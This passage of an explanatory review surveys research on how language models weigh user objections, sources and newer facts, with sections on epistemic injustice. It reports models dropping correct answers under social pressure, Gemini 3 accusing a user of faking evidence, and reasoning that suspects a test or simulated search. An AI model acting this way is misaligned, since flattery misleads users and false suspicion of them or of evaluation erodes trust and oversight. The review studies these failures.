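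GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see, but these models are now old. Each piece of advice came with a stated accuracy, which the farmer can't supply. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too sensitive to criticism, though training that reduces this sensitivity may also make them resist reliable sources.

### Wrong answers that survive a challenge

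Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, found that most of the models they tested held to wrong answers more than to correct ones, which makes this persistence more harmful. They put 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about medical research to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Another model, playing the user, challenged each answer four times. It first expressed mild confusion, then reasserted a view or brought up a related misconception, then gave a personal or anecdotal counterexample, and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted.

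For each model, Kim and colleagues calculated a "Sticky Incorrect Ratio":

*SIR = share of wrong answers that survive all four challenges ÷ share of right answers that survive*

A ratio of 1 means that the model keeps right and wrong answers equally often. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones, so it was about 2.7 times as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one. The ratios of OpenAI's models ranged from 1.8 to 5.1, and those of Google's from about 1.1 to 1.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a ratio of 0.7, was the only model that gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. It was more selective than the others but still unreliable, because it abandoned about 84% of all its answers.

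A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that models resist correction. Kim and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. A user can't easily contradict a hedged answer, so if many of the wrong answers were "maybe", that would explain why they survived. A model that abandons a wrong answer may also replace it with another, for example by moving from "no" to "maybe". The challenges contained little evidence, so the measure shows that pressure alone removes more correct answers than wrong ones, but not how these models would respond to a sound objection.

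The same researchers also challenged the models' diagnoses in 897 written case reports. Google's models and OpenAI's reasoning models generally abandoned the most diagnoses after the third challenge, which was personal or anecdotal. Gemini 3 Pro still kept 94% of its diagnoses after two challenges, 84% after the anecdote and 81% after the last challenge. If these models dismissed knowledge from experience, the anecdote should have been among the weaker challenges. But an AI model invented the anecdotes, and they always came third, so the models may have been responding partly to being challenged repeatedly.

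### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A recent benchmark for tutoring in statics, the mechanics of structures at rest, provides evidence against the fourth part of the claim, that models undervalue objections most where their training was thin. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) used 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in roofs and bridges. They took 98 from textbooks and wrote the other 102.

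Thirteen models first solved the problems alone. A simulated student then gave each model a correct solution but insisted that the solution was wrong. The student said that friends, a professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution to only 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, while GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rejected half. Skill at solving problems did not reliably predict whether a model would stand by a correct solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second when the models worked alone, with 95.5% correct, but seventh at standing by correct solutions, with 78%.

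Most models confirmed correct solutions less often for the original problems than for those from textbooks. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose published scores imply that it confirmed 86 of the 98 textbook solutions but only 70 of the 102 original ones, a difference of 19 points. The original problems weren't much harder for it, since its scores on the two sets when working alone were within 5 points of each other. Three open models had gaps of about 15 points, but they were also about 9 points worse at solving the original problems, so ability may explain part of their gaps.

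Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may defend solutions to familiar published problems more firmly, but they did not test whether the textbook problems were in any model's training data. They also ran each model only once per problem. They never asked a neutral question about correct work, so some models may doubt unfamiliar work with or without a student's encouragement.

If familiarity is the right explanation, models yield more on unfamiliar topics. Like Huang and Zhang's results, that would count against the simple form of the claim. The narrower form, that models undervalue objections about exceptions to well-documented rules, could still be true. The truss problems can't test this because the student's objection was always mistaken.

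### The model that would not accept the date

What a person tells a model can contradict its training data because the world has changed since the data was collected. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it rejected his statement that the year was 2025.

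Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and search results. It accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. He then realised he had not switched on its search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the headlines he had given it, found they were true, told him he had been "right about everything" and apologised.

The incident is one user's anecdote, but it includes an unusually direct comparison. The model rejected search results when Karpathy showed them to it, then accepted the same news when it found the news through its own search.

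Other users saw similar reasoning in ordinary work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* is a first-hand account of asking the model to edit an issue of a newsletter about AI. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, gave the correct date of 18 November 2025. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model took this date to be in the future, treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and doubted that GPT-5 existed. It edited the text anyway, so a user who read only the final answer might not have noticed these errors.

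Reasoning summaries that another user posted in February 2026 show that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes treated its search results as possibly fake. Asked who led the US Department of War, it found recent news pages and gave the right name, but its reasoning described the 2026 dates as a warning sign and raised the possibility that the pages were satire or came from an alternate reality. Other summaries raised the possibilities that the search results were simulated and that someone was testing the model. The user reported that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after a lot of unnecessary reasoning.

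### How surprising evidence comes to look like deception

The updating rule shows how a model could reach such a conclusion through steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose a model thinks there is only a 1% chance that the year is 2025, and a user shows it news articles from that year. Such articles are easy to find if it is 2025, but otherwise someone must have faked them, and suppose one user in 20 would do that. The articles then have a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability that it is 2025 from 1% to only about 17%, so the model concludes that the user is probably lying.

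More articles from the user hardly help, because a user who would fake one would probably fake ten. Search results are stronger evidence if the model thinks the user can't tamper with them. If the chance that a search returns fake articles is one in a thousand, the probability that it is 2025 rises to about 91%. But search results are weaker evidence if the model suspects that it is in a test, because a tester could have faked them too. Developers do test models in invented settings, so the suspicion has some basis.

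The model's mistake was starting at a probability of 1%. Companies release models months after the training data end, and people keep using them long afterwards, so a model whose data stop in 2024 should expect the current year to be later. If it had started at 50%, the same articles would have raised the probability to about 95%.

Starting from 1% is overconfidence rather than undervaluing, but it soon affects how the model treats the user. Once the model concludes that someone has probably faked the evidence, it has reason to distrust whatever that person says next.

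A model is fairly unlikely to doubt the farmer's report that low ground stays wet in spring, because that is ordinary. It is more likely to doubt an unusual report, such as a patient's description of a drug reaction that no doctor has recorded. A search can't confirm the patient's account, because nobody has published what happened.

Commercial chatbots have made a similar mistake about breaking news. On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, as Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

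Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the main problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search, since OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. A Perplexity spokesperson said the company's system had flagged *Wired*'s question as "likely fraud". That label probably led the system to use less computing power on the question, so it may have done less to check the news that most needed checking.

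### Newer facts that lose to older ones

These cases are vivid, but they are not controlled experiments. Experiments on newer facts show that models often give an old answer even when they have learned the new one, with no distrust of a source involved.

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged most of its provinces, reducing their number from 63 to 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models on the change and found that at least 20 had learned about it. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. When the question included a date after the reform, some models answered correctly every time.

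Where the date appeared also mattered. In a smaller follow-up on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt of 12 models that weren't using extended reasoning, and ten still gave only the old province at least 68% of the time. When reasoning was on and the question itself included the date, in a phrase such as "as of", seven of eight models stopped giving outdated answers. This fits the newsletter case, in which Gemini 3 had the right date in its system prompt and explained it away.

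*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes the same conflict inside the weights of open models. The weights hold both an old fact and the newer one that replaced it, and the model gives the old one. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61 to 81% of such cases. Training text spans many years, so it probably mentions the older fact more often. This resembles the fourth part of the claim, in that plentiful knowledge crowds out scarce knowledge. But nobody disputed the model's answers in these tests, and adding a date often corrected them, so the tests don't show that a model would resist a person who pointed out the change.

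Other experiments supplied the conflicting information directly, and most of the models tested accepted it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied passage 94% to 100% of the time, even when it contradicted facts they had learned in training with high certainty. According to that paper's review of earlier work, even an irrelevant passage can make models disregard what they learned in training, and models usually accept a false passage if it is fluent but reject one made by a crude substitution, such as swapping one name for another. So trained knowledge isn't a general barrier to new information. Karpathy's evidence seems to have failed because the model treated it as implausible.

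The farmer's situation is a little different, because the planting guide may be in the conversation too. Phan and Nguyen cite a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which models accepted coherent evidence that contradicted their memory, but often kept to their memory when they were also given evidence that supported it. The guide and one sentence from the farmer would give a model that kind of mixed evidence.

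*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt changed models' answers less readily for facts that change often than for facts that never change. The opposite would be more useful, because an answer that was right in training is more likely to be out of date if the fact changes often. The result also seems to conflict with the idea that models are easier to sway when they are uncertain, since training text should contain conflicting versions of facts that change often and so leave models less certain about them.

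Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, found that smaller and larger models fail for different reasons. Smaller models rarely noticed that new information conflicted with what they had learned. Larger models noticed the conflict and could judge whether the fact was the kind that changes, but they failed to act on that judgment.

### Whether newer models still do this

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether the latest models still dismiss evidence of the date. The closest recent evidence is about whether models look for changes at all. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) gave eight leading models a search tool and asked them about people who had died or left office after the models' training data ended. Some questions were direct, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive. Others asked for recommendations, such as veteran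 British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. Without search, each model had recommended the person every time, so it had to discover the change to avoid recommending them again.

Three of the models scored as follows on deaths, using their own companies' search tools:

| Model | Asked directly, high effort | Asked for recommendations, low effort | Asked for recommendations, high effort |
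|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54% | 87.5% |

When asked directly, these models found the news and accepted it. They included Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to the model that had argued with Karpathy, although a death is easier to accept than an unexpected year. Developers have since released newer models.

The models' failures on recommendations came mostly from not searching. Phukan and colleagues gave the models the same search tool and tested them at low and high reasoning effort. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. In those combinations, at most a quarter of the failures could have come from a model that saw the news and recommended the person anyway. More reasoning helped almost entirely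 because it led models to check. Models also checked whether officials were still in office more often than whether people were still alive, probably because officials change regularly.

A person who objects during a conversation can directly raise a question that the model had not been asked. If an editor replies that Hoare died in March, the model has a specific claim to look up, and these results suggest that it would usually confirm the claim. The farmer's objection can also prompt a search, but the search would return the same planting dates that the model already had.

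## How a source's label changes its weight

When a search can't settle the question, the model has to decide how far to trust the farmer. Researchers study how models make such judgments by keeping the information the same and changing only the named source. The sources are usually invented, so the model can judge them only by a label, such as "a cardiologist" or "an algorithm", and sometimes a record of past predictions.

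### A human expert or an algorithm

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, measured trust in two ways and got opposite results. They first asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, all current in mid-2024, to rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. The models answered on a scale of 1 to 100, with no information about how well either performed. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (the smaller version of Llama 3). People had shown a similar preference in an older survey, trusting the human more on 77% of the tasks.

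The researchers then had the same models bet $100 on either an expert or an algorithm to predict a new case. Each prompt listed ten past cases with the expert's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the true outcome. Either the expert or the algorithm had been right nine times, and the other had been right five times. The six tasks included diagnosing heart disease and predicting students' results and which offenders would reoffend.

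The algorithm had the better record in half of the prompts, so a model that only counted correct predictions would have chosen it half the time. The models chose it about 70% of the time for students' results and for reoffending. Their preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of cases and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly better at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm, and in three it was significantly better when the stronger predictor was the human.

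Some preference for the algorithm could be reasonable, since formulas have often beaten experts at predictions like these. But suppose someone starts out thinking every level of accuracy is equally likely, then sees the expert get nine predictions right and the algorithm five. They should conclude that the expert is about 97% likely to be the better predictor, a likelihood ratio of about 30. A model should therefore keep betting on the algorithm only if its starting odds in the algorithm's favour were more than about 30 to 1.

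In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The coefficients of their statistical analysis imply roughly these rates of correct bets on a typical task:

| Models | Correct bets when the expert had the better record | Correct bets when the algorithm had the better record |
|---|---|---|
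| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The bias towards algorithms was clear in 2024 (p < 0.001) but borderline in the rerun (p = 0.06). Most of the improvement came from models reading the records better. Among smaller models in the rerun, the odds of a correct bet were still about four times as high when the algorithm was the better predictor, down from nearly eight times in 2024. When the records are as different as nine and five, a bias of that size rarely changes a newer model's bet. It might do so more often with closer records, which the researchers did not test.

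The label probably caused the original bias. When Bo and colleagues described both predictors in the reoffending task as algorithms, named A and B, the 2024 models chose each about half the time.

Stated trust changed in the opposite direction. In the rerun, only GPT-5's average ratings for algorithms and experts differed significantly, with algorithms rated higher, but all six models gave the algorithm the higher rating significantly more often than chance. Bo and colleagues suggest that newer training text may be more favourable to AI, or that the models' reasoning may have changed, but they could not tell which. In both years, a model's ratings did not predict its bets well. A developer who wants to know whether a model respects farmers' judgment would learn little by asking it.

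An earlier experiment with GPT-4 found a much smaller bias against people. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had the model combine two numerical predictions into one. They labelled each prediction as a human's, a machine-learning model's or neither, and showed the model how far off each source had been in the previous round. They then worked out how much weight GPT-4 had given each prediction:

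*weight of A = distance from B to the final answer ÷ (distance from A to the final answer + distance from B to the final answer)*

On a scale of 0 to 100, an unlabelled source with no previous error had a weight of about 61. Labelling the source as human lowered its weight by 1.5 points, while labelling it as a machine made no significant difference. If a person predicted 60 and a machine 80, that reduction would move the final answer by only 0.3.

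Feng and colleagues also claim that GPT-4 penalized human errors more heavily than machine errors, but their table doesn't support this. Compared with an unlabelled source, each additional unit of error lowered a human's weight by an extra 0.063 points and a machine's by an extra 0.075. Both figures have a standard error of 0.022, so the two penalties were about the same size. But with no previous error, GPT-4 gave the machine about 1.8 points more weight than the human.

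### Experts, friends and other language models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that models preferred human experts over another language model. The study tested four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) on three sets of 300 yes-or-no questions, one each for reading, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment.

In the first experiment, the prompt ended with an answer attributed to one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. That answer was right half the time under every label. In the second, one human and one language model gave opposite answers, and the researchers looked at the cases where the model being tested abandoned the answer it had given without advice.

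| Questions | Gave the wrong answer after nine experts did | Gave the wrong answer after nine language models did | Changes that went to the expert's side | Changes that went to the friend's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 37% | 16% | 91% | 40% |
| Reasoning | 39% | 16% | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 39% | 81% | 28% |

The four models got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice, so nine mistaken language models barely affected them. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models. But when a friend and another language model disagreed, models that changed their answer chose the other language model's answer more often than the friend's. These changes occurred on only 4 to 13% of questions.

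For Llama 3.3, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure how far the advice moved the model's confidence on the reading questions. When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the odds the model assigned to that answer rose by a factor of about 2,900 on average, compared with about 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. These factors are the likelihood ratios that the model applied to the advice. The word "expert" had a huge effect, but the factors don't establish that it was excessive. Nine real experts who agreed would usually be right, and the model had no evidence that the researchers had chosen the experts' answers at random.

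These results don't contradict Bo and colleagues' findings, because the two studies gave the models different information. Bajaj and Tiganj's models saw a title and an answer but no track record, so only the title indicated how reliable the source was. In Bo and colleagues' betting test, the models had a track record but often neglected it when it was a person's. The studies also compared people with different machines. A statistical algorithm for predicting reoffending is a specialised tool, while another language model probably has much the same knowledge as the model it advises. When Bo and colleagues replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent" in their ratings test, trust in the machine fell.

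The results suggest that these models have no general bias for or against people. The models give a lot of weight to a person's professional title when nothing else is known, but none to the fact that the person is human. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) likewise found in *Who Endorsed It?* that the same one-line endorsement generally swayed models more as the endorser's rank rose, even when the endorsement was wrong.

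### A user or a document

A model receives the farmer's objection as a user message and a planting guide as a document. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how models weigh these two sources against what they learned in training. They tested 27 models: two versions of GPT-4o and eight of Llama 3 and 3.1, all from 2024, and 17 from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025. Developers have since released several newer generations.

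The models answered about 2,500 multiple-choice questions, roughly half on common sense and half on school mathematics. Each question came in 13 versions. One had no added statement, and the other 12 had one from the user, one from a document, or both in either order. Each statement gave either the right answer or one set wrong answer. For a question about where a revolving door serves as a security measure, the user's statement might be "The answer is bank, I assume" and the document's "The answer is bank, documents say."

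Li and colleagues estimated how much a correct statement raised a model's odds of answering correctly when it came from the user and when it came from a document, then divided the user's effect by the document's. The ratio was below 1, meaning that the same correct answer helped more when it came from a document, in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, and it averaged 0.9. For GPT-4o on mathematics, a correct statement multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.6 when it came from a document and by about 1.2 when it came from the user.

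Wording could explain some of this, because "I assume" signals less certainty than "documents say". But it probably doesn't explain all of it. On the mathematics questions, users mostly said things like "I calculate", yet the average ratio for these short statements was 0.84, almost the same as for common sense (0.85).

The preference for documents nearly vanished in a second version with more specific statements, each of which gave the answer in a full sentence about the question. The user's sentences used phrases such as "I've seen" or "my experience", and the documents' used phrases such as "recent findings". The ratios were 0.97 for common sense and 0.99 for mathematics. Both the content and the phrasing had changed, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning experience helped. But if these models had dismissed claims because they came from experience, the gap should have grown.

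The order of the statements mattered more than their source. On the common-sense questions, when the user's statement came second, just before the question, the user typically had 29% of the total influence and the document had 22%. When the document came second, it had 36% and the user had 20%. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports even more arbitrary preferences among four meaningless codes. One version of Cohere's Command model chose the code RV in 47 of 48 replies, while Grok 3 chose whichever code came first in all 50. If an experiment always names the human second, the effect of position could therefore look like a judgment about people.

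### How training changes the balance

Li and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training shifted weight from users to documents. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. It was also lower when Qwen3 reasoned before answering (0.80) than when it answered immediately (0.89). The researchers suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, though they did not test this. The shift is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that a Llama model used a passage less when it was presented as the user's own view.

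Giving users less weight than documents can improve a model's answers. In one set of averages, models kept a right answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and 31% of the time when a document did. They accepted a correct answer 87% of the time from a user and 90% of the time from a document. The extra doubt about users therefore preserved ten more right answers per 100 wrong statements and lost three corrections per 100 correct ones. By these figures, it would reduce accuracy only if users were right in more than about 77% of their disagreements with the model. An experienced farmer talking about his own field might be right that often, but most users asking about school mathematics probably wouldn't be.

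A bigger problem was that models deferred too easily to both sources. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of correct statements but keeps fewer than half of its right answers when a source contradicts them. At least two-thirds of the models were impressionable for each kind of source and question.

The researchers then tried to make two of the small models more selective. They trained one copy of each on questions without added statements. They trained another on a mixture in which 70% of the examples included correct, wrong or conflicting statements and the target was always the right answer.

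| Model | Training | Kept its right answer against a wrong statement | Accepted a correct statement when it had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 18% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | Questions alone | 31% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mixture | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Questions alone | 38% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixture | 59% | 65% |

The mixed training did make Qwen3 more selective. Before it, the model accepted 92% of correct statements but also gave up 82% of its right answers when a source contradicted them, so it barely distinguished correct statements from incorrect ones. Afterward, it was about twice as likely to accept a correct statement as to give up a right answer. When the user and the document disagreed, its accuracy rose from 60% to 74%. Its scores on two general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

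But the training also made both models harder to correct. Qwen3 failed to adopt 35% of correct statements after training, up from 8%, though Li and colleagues describe the trained models as still very willing to accept corrections.

The selectivity the models learned may not help the farmer either. The statements contained no evidence, so a model could identify the correct ones only by using what it had already learned. The training probably taught the models to check claims against that knowledge, which works for school mathematics. A claim about the lower half of a field would fail this check whether it was true or false, because the models have learned nothing that could confirm it.

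### Institutions, popularity and repetition

Models also give some kinds of source more weight than others on matters their training could not have covered. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the model's answer. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users.

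That ranking makes sense for a date of birth, which a civil registry records. It is a poor guide to whether a particular field will drain, because a government agency may have no data on the field, while the individual who farms it has watched it for years. The researchers found that most models slightly preferred newspapers from the same place as the subject over newspapers from elsewhere, which gives some weight to local knowledge. But every model more consistently favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

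Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. A model that counts repetitions would give too much weight to a farmer who says the same thing three times. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and preserved most of the preferences between sources.

Models may give a source the wrong weight because they misjudge its reliability, or because they judge it correctly but don't act on that judgment. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for both problems by attributing claims to sources with known reliability scores. How much models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with a source's actual reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When models rated each source first, the correlation with actual reliability was still only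 0.09, but the correlation with their own ratings was 0.46. This suggests that the models acted on their ratings to some extent, but the ratings were poor. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at judging sources.

If the same holds for people, a model that underestimates farmers needs better information about how often they are right, because better reasoning alone won't correct the error. Telling it to be fair may not help much either, since *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that telling models not to be biased did not override their preferences among news sources.

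### The same record with a different explanation

A label can also describe how a person came to know something. Guan (2026) tested this in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* with an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast each week whether the river would rise or fall. The prompt showed 20 weeks of forecasts and results, in which one man was right 18 times and the other ten. Guan then asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, how likely various explanations of village events were when one man or the other endorsed them. One explanation was that goat pens had caused a summer fever.

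Five of the six models gave these natural explanations more credence when the better forecaster endorsed them, by 18 to 30 points out of 100. The exception, Llama 3.3, gave him more credence on further river forecasts but hardly any more on anything else.

Guan then changed only the better forecaster's account of his method. In one version the forecaster said he read a marked post in the water, in another that a river spirit told him, and in a third that he had an "intuitive sense" of the river. His advantage shrank in every model when he credited the spirit. It fell from 23 points to 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 12 points to slightly below zero for GPT-5, which therefore gave his forecasts no more weight than those of a man who did no better than chance.

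Intuition is closer to the Iowa farmer's case, because it is a skill that its holder can't explain and involves no spirits. The models also believed the forecaster less when he credited intuition. His advantage fell from 19 points to 11 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 26 to 11 in Qwen3.5. These drops were about as large as when he credited the spirit, or larger. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, his advantage with intuition was between those for the post and the spirit. Guan suggests that Haiku and Qwen may discount any method that nobody can check.

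Of these experiments, this one comes closest to direct evidence for the fourth part of the claim, because the record was fixed and the models gave less weight to the man whose knowledge was tacit. Still, some discount may have been justified. The comparison was about the causes of village events, and someone who measures the river might reasonably seem better at working out what causes a fever than someone who senses when the water will rise. For the river itself, 18 correct forecasts out of 20 are strong evidence however he made them, but Guan reports no comparison of the post and intuition on further river forecasts. The test also used only eight pairs of explanations.

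Another of Guan's experiments suggests that a label's effect depends on the subject being discussed. In ten of twelve comparisons, models rated vague New Age statements as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a physicist, although people in 24 countries had favoured the physicist. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most comparisons favoured the physicist. By analogy, a model might find a farmer more credible when he talks about mud than when he talks about soil chemistry, regardless of how much he knows about each.

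A label such as "domain expert" marks the speaker as reliable, which the model can't assume when a stranger objects from experience. Most of these experiments also give every source the same statement, so they leave out the farmer's main advantage, which is that he has seen something no document records. The experiments can measure how much weight a model gives to a kind of source, but researchers can judge whether that weight is correct only if the prompt also includes a record of how often the source was right.

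The betting test could be adapted to tacit knowledge. The prompt would list 20 springs in which a farmer and a moisture sensor each predicted whether the lower half of a field would drain in time, and were right equally often. The farmer's only explanation would be that he knows the ground. If a model consistently preferred the sensor's prediction for the next spring, the two track records could not explain that preference.

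## Speakers whose knowledge carries little formal authority

A farmer who objects to a planting plan has no title such as "cardiologist" to give his objection weight. Other people may have even less standing because of their race, dialect or lack of schooling. Philosophers studied this disadvantage before language models existed, and some now argue that the models reproduce it.

### Two kinds of epistemic injustice

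In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé. She is right, but her fiancé's father tells her, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses this scene in *Testimonial Injustice* to introduce the injustice of the title, in which prejudice makes a hearer believe a speaker less than the evidence warrants.

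Fricker holds that hearers should believe a speaker to the degree that the evidence suggests the speaker is telling the truth. By that standard, testimonial injustice is a form of undervaluing caused by prejudice. She thinks prejudice usually lowers a speaker's credibility a little and rarely makes people reject something obviously true. The loss matters most when it takes credibility below the level needed for belief. Likewise, a prejudiced adviser who gave the Iowa farmer's objection too little weight might still withdraw the plan, unless the weight was far too low.

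People can also give a speaker too little credit through an honest mistake. Fricker imagines a specialist in ethics who looks up a fellow academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a theory in her field, she gives his view less weight than a colleague's. He is an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker does not count this as testimonial injustice, and would not even if the search had been careless, because the mistake involves no prejudice.

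*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) explains that hermeneutical injustice happens when others misunderstand a person's experience, or don't recognise it at all, because a society's shared concepts come mostly from its dominant groups. One of the paper's examples is transgender people, who may struggle to get healthcare, work or housing in societies where few people understand that gender can vary. The Iowa farmer also lacks words for part of what he knows, but that alone is not hermeneutical injustice, because some knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is impossible for anyone to describe fully, whatever their place in society.

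### The argument that models commit them

Kay and colleagues gave the first full account of epistemic injustice in generative AI. They knew of only one earlier paper focused on the subject, a narrower 2023 study of conversational AI. In their account, models learn prejudices from web text and favour the voices that appear there most often. The models then repeat these biases to very large audiences, who may think the output is objective.

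The evidence on these speakers is mostly about what models write. In January 2023, the company NewsGuard gave 100 prompts based on false stories to GPT-3.5, which complied with 80 of them. GPT-4 complied with all 100 that March. In one case, GPT-3.5 repeated the false claim that grieving families of the 2018 Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors". Such text can discredit the families, but the testers had asked for it, so the result doesn't show that the model gave the families' word too little weight.

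To reach the conclusion that models wrong the people who talk to them, the argument needs four premises:

1. Models learn from text which kinds of people to believe.
2. That text gives some people less credit than they deserve.
3. Models apply what they learned to their users.
4. A shortfall that arises in this way is an injustice, even though a machine produces it.

Models could learn whom to believe from post-training as well as from pretraining text. Li and colleagues found that post-training changes how much weight models give to users and documents. Guan found that models distinguish more sharply than people do between spiritual and natural knowledge, and considers both origins possible. Models could have learned this distinction from the text, or developers could have trained them to be respectful about faith and strict about science. Separating the two explanations would require comparing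 base models with their post-trained versions.

Text also records many cases in which people without credentials were right. After Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply, residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. Officials dismissed them until researchers found alarming levels of lead. Kay and colleagues treat this dismissal as testimonial injustice, but a model trained on accounts of Flint could also learn to take residents' complaints seriously.

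Giving some people less credit can also be correct, because people with credentials are often more accurate. Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes to judge credibility quickly, and that using a reliable one may be entirely proper. A cardiologist probably knows more about hearts than most patients. But a model makes a mistake when it applies that ranking to questions on which the less qualified person knows more, as the Cumbrian farmers did about fenced sheep.

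Leaving people out of the training text is also different from discrediting them. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared how widely each of 7,613 languages is spoken with how much of it appears online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the main sources of training data, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has far more than its share. Khanna and Li put 27% of languages in a group that is stronger than the median in everyday life and weaker than the median online, which is a looser standard than their description of the group as spoken by millions yet nearly absent online. These gaps make a model ignorant of what Javanese farmers know, but they don't show how it would respond if one of those farmers corrected it.

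A model that learned a prejudice from text might not apply it to users, and only experiments can show whether it does. It could reproduce a stereotype in a story but ignore it when weighing a user's objection, especially if developers trained it not to judge people by race or sex.

One objection to the last premise is that a machine may hold no prejudice. If injustice requires something morally bad in the hearer's judgment, as Fricker argues, a model's mistake looks more like the careless web search. One reply is that institutions can be unjust too. Fricker argues in her lecture *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* that juries, police forces and complaints panels also need to give people a fair hearing. A company that offers a model as an adviser to millions of people might have the same duty.

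In another reply, *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, Lowe (2024) discusses prejudice against what people say as well as against who they are. On this view, removing prejudice against speakers would leave much of the injustice in place. This account may fit language models better, since a model can discount a claim for mentioning intuition even when it has no information about the speaker.

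Philosophers continue to extend the idea to machines. Mollema (2025) includes automated prejudice against speakers in a broader classification of AI-related injustices, and *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* traces some of these injustices to social structures rather than to particular faulty systems. But a patient whose accurate report a model ignores is no better off if the mistake involves no injustice, so how much models undervalue such reports matters either way.

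### Users the model takes to be educated

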